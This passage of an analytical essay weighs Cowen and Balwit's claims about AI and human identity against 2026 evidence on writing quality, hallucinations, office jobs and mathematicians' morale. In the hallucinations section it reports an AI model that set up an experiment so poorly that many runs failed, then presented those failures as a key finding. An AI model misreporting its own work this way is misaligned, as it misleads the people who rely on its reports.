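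*AI as Liberation*, published in the religious journal First Things, takes the most optimistic view of the crisis that Cowen and Balwit describe. Its writer thinks that ambitious professionals have learned to judge themselves by their degrees and promotions, and that AI will take away much of that prestige. This is close to Cowen and Balwit's own diagnosis, but the writer welcomes the loss because it may send people back to faith. The article draws on the computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who argues that religion gives people commitments they have to keep in person, such as prayer, which a machine can't do on their behalf, however well it does it.

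Religion is a better answer to the fear of uselessness than a new hobby, since the worth of a prayer does not depend on skill. But the writer gives no evidence that professionals who lose standing turn to religion, and this answer does little for people who do not believe.

### Lederman's case for grief

Harvey Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* is a good test of Cowen and Balwit's claim of crisis, though he was not replying to them. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, published the essay in 2025 on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He writes that since the release of ChatGPT he has had fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may someday lose their job, and he asks whether the dread is justified. He considers the views of several optimists, including Balwit's employer, Dario Amodei, who has suggested that hunter-gatherers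 might have thought life meaningless without hunting.

Lederman first considers the worry that if machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer live for discovery. He grew up admiring such lives, but he concludes that being first is not what matters. If an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still saved many people. The example is less comforting for scientists who come after the machines, since the drug would already be available and finding it again would help no one.

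The argument therefore has to depend on useful work, where Lederman concedes more. He thinks that meeting other people's needs makes the helper's life better, and that the end of such work would be a real loss. But he denies that it would be a loss overall, because he says most work is bad for the people who do it, and without it they would still have love, art and projects they choose for their own sake, like training for a marathon. He also finds it narcissistic to mourn the end of disease because you will never be the hero who cures it.

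He compares the loss to one he saw in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. The local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge. Every hundred yards of the walk to the summer pastures behind one village has its own name. Young people now drive up and do not speak the dialect. The old people grieve for what is disappearing, but they do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal.

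By this reasoning, Cowen and Balwit can be right both that people will lose something important and that life will be far better. Weiss's description of the change as the greatest identity crisis in human history seems less well supported. Lederman expects the change to be hardest on people who have already built their lives around work, especially American professionals, who define themselves by their degrees and jobs. He thinks their children will manage. If so, one class of people would have a painful few decades, though a very fast change could make it worse. Lederman admits that he may not adapt himself.

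He also gives a reason to doubt that adapting would end the distress. If the grief is reasonable, a person can learn to use Claude expertly, keep a good job and still grieve without being mistaken.

Lederman's essay bears on Balwit's hesitation over whether to take a hard question to Claude or to her partner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that loving parents might one day hand child-rearing to robots, because the robots would be more patient. Lederman is not so sure. He thinks that when the needs are small, the value people get from helping each other may outweigh the advantage of having a machine do it better. That would give Balwit a reason to ask her partner, at least when not much depends on the answer.

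These arguments do not relieve one part of Lederman's dread. He feels part of the larger human effort to understand the world, even from what he calls "a little backwater", because he can follow enough of what the leading people are doing. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that superintelligent machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Cowen's daily question about how to stay relevant would then have no good answer. Lederman believes love and art would more than make up for the loss, but he does not suggest how to regain that sense of belonging.

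## How the essay's forecasts compare with events since

In December 2026, almost nineteen months after the essay appeared, most of Cowen and Balwit's predictions were still hard to check because the public passages give no dates or measures. One exception is Balwit's forecast that the models' writing would soon match and then surpass hers, which a test could settle. Cowen's remark about hallucinations can also be compared with what the models have done since.

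Other claims are too vague to score. The hope that AI can bring an age of flourishing is a claim about what is possible, so a few bad years would not refute it. Cowen and Balwit predict an identity crisis but don't say how many people it would have to trouble, how badly, or by when. The system that Cowen says "cannot last" could last another thirty years without proving him wrong. But mathematics is now a good case for examining whether the discomfort Balwit described has spread to other people as machines overtook them.

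### Writing and office work

A fair test of Balwit's forecast would give her and a current model the same brief, remove the names, and ask people who rely on such memos to choose between the results. She set a high bar by comparing AI with herself, an unusually good writer. In 2024 she had compared it with whoever would otherwise do a task. She also gave no date beyond "soon," so readers could disagree about when to judge the forecast.

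Users of recent models disagree about their prose. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5*, a newsletter post about an Anthropic model, calls the model's writing "a little less painful to read" but begs readers not to let it write for them. *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is more favorable. The reviewers got writing they wanted to keep, though the model tended to add copy the task did not need. All of these reviewers knew which model they were reading, and wanting to keep a draft does not show that it is better than a good colleague's.

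Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a more careful test on its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research planning and short research reports. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

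*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so 65% doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

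In November Epoch tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) again found none that met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison of human and machine writing judged by a model.

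Balwit's forecast had probably not come true by then for documents whose author has to decide what matters, such as strategy documents. It may have come true for talking points and routine memos, which require less judgment. Epoch's results come from one small employer with its own standards for good work, and allowing a single attempt is stricter than normal office work, where a manager sends a draft back with comments. A person working with Claude could do much better than Claude did alone.

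The direction of change favors Balwit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out and has since reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. Some of that gain may come from better software around the models. The projects also lean toward design, architecture, video and audio, so the index is a much better measure of AI's progress at paid work in general than at writing prose.

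### Cowen's remark about hallucinations

Cowen called it a fool's trap to dismiss AI because it hallucinates. He was right to warn people against using a current defect as a reason to stop thinking about what comes next, though he did not say that errors are harmless.

Mathematicians learned this particularly quickly. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as believing that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger did not disagree but noted that things could change quickly, since a few months earlier AI had never proved a new theorem. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis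 working with Claude. The problem had been open for 167 years, and the work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese press report. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

Hairer's doubt was about originality, not hallucination, but he too was judging the future by what the models could not yet do.

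Mathematics also shows why a model that makes things up can still be very useful. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A model can produce any number of false steps while writing such a proof, and Lean will reject them all. Most offices have no similar checker, so a person has to find the mistakes in a memo or market analysis, and the draft isn't worth having if that takes too long.

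The mistakes have also become harder to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, by which he meant as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He wrote that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and that this makes them harder to describe. Hong and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The data was real, so a reader looking for made-up facts would have missed the problem.

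Models are also still unreliable. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about half as long. That is good progress, but it still leaves plenty of failures. Marcus was right in 2025 that errors matter when you decide whether to rely on a model, but they were a poor guide to how much models would soon be able to do.

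### Tasks and jobs

AI has taken over programming more completely than any other office work, at least at the companies that build AI. Linford (2026) reports in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code. The figure comes from an October 2026 securities filing and covers code contributions in September. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

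These figures do not mean that Anthropic needs 90% fewer engineers, because the amount of code is probably a poor measure of work. If Claude's share had been exactly 90% throughout the quarter, the remaining tenth would still have been 4.5 times as much code as an engineer contributed in 2024, and people are unlikely to have typed that much more. Engineers at the company also increasingly direct and review what Claude writes, which a count of lines does not measure.

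When a machine takes over one of the tasks in a job, the effect on the job depends on how the employer uses the time saved. Suppose an analyst spends two days a week drafting reports and three days on everything else, and AI takes over the drafting at no cost. The employer could get the same output from 60% of the staff, or keep everyone and get two-thirds more output. If customers want a lot more analysis at the new price, the employer doesn't have to lay anyone off. Checking the drafts also takes up some of the saved time. Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech group at MIT, discusses the difference between automating tasks and automating jobs with Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

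Epoch is a small example. It dropped basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and it now partly automates making them in its daily work. In the same month, Mantell and Stewart advertised new positions at Epoch, some in design.

Call centers are a harder case because answering routine questions is most of the job. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

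The joint essay does not depend on job losses, but they are relevant to Cowen and Balwit's disagreement. Call center work is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and employment in it fell about 5% in nearly three years. That fits Cowen's forecast of no mass unemployment better than it fits what Balwit expected in 2024. But her forecast runs until 2029, going by the current title of her earlier essay, and the models have improved a great deal since call center employment began to fall.

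### Mathematicians and their standing

Mathematicians are a nearly ideal test of the essay's claim about identity, because many take pride in a rare kind of thinking that machines suddenly became very good at. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician.

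Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three early-career mathematicians at MIT, surveyed their peers about AI's effect on them for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). They collected anonymous answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate. The survey asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 69.9% said less likely.

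That number is striking, but Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through department email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question covered only the direction of change, so a slight doubt counted as much as a decision to quit. It also did not mention AI, although the questions around it did, and some respondents may have had other reasons for their answers. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and the Riemann proof came later still, so the mood may well have worsened since.

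The 69.9% figure also combines fear for a career with the loss of worth that Balwit described, though the written answers help separate them. Some respondents worried about money. One pointed out that $2,000 worth of AI use is much cheaper than a postdoc at $40,000 a year, and did not trust administrators to choose well. Another worried less about getting a permanent post than about what value they would bring to it five or ten years later. A third found it hard to do research when it felt as if "none of the individual work will matter much in the future". One had written up several proofs found by AI and thought the results were nice and good for a CV, but added, "I am not proud of them." This answer illustrates the essay's psychological claim more clearly than Balwit's own story does, because the respondent felt no pride in work that they thought would help their career.

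Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written answers, chosen at random from those they had permission to quote, so the quotations don't show how common each feeling was. DeepTech, reading the survey's charts, reports that more than three-quarters of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI. Over half of those who used it for research did not enjoy doing so. Even so, of the 181 people who answered a question about how they pay for a subscription, 62% said they paid at least part of it themselves. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

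These mathematicians are adapting, as Cowen and Balwit advise, and many are unhappy about it. Refusing to adapt does not protect them much. One respondent's lab had agreed to work on a problem with little AI and to use none for ideas. A visiting graduate student saw a presentation of the unfinished work and then sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to apply a similar idea to hiring by relying more on talks, discussion and oral examination, instead of treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

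This looks like the "AI Effect" again, with understanding as what machines have not taken over. Dismissing the declaration for that reason would be unfair, because its point about understanding may be correct. Lean confirmed the Riemann proof, for example, before people had worked out how it goes. But for understanding to replace priority as the source of a mathematician's standing, departments have to start hiring for it, and a student applying for jobs this winter cannot wait for that.

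Age and job security seem to matter a great deal. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) wrote that "at this stage in my career, AI is a fantastic tool", and listed uses from proving new theorems to proofreading exams. Baker worries about what the field could lose, but does not sound personally diminished. Cowen, who had tenure, was in much the same position. Lederman expected people who had already built their lives around work to suffer most and the next generation to manage. But early-career mathematicians are suffering too, perhaps because they have already adopted the profession's idea of success without getting the job that was supposed to come with it.

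It is much less clear how far this extends beyond mathematics. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2026 survey found widespread public worry about humans' sense of purpose, yet Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Mathematicians are also a poor guide to workers who never based their self-respect on being clever. The former call center workers in Revelio's data might be a better guide, but Revelio recorded where they went and what they earned, not what they now think of themselves.
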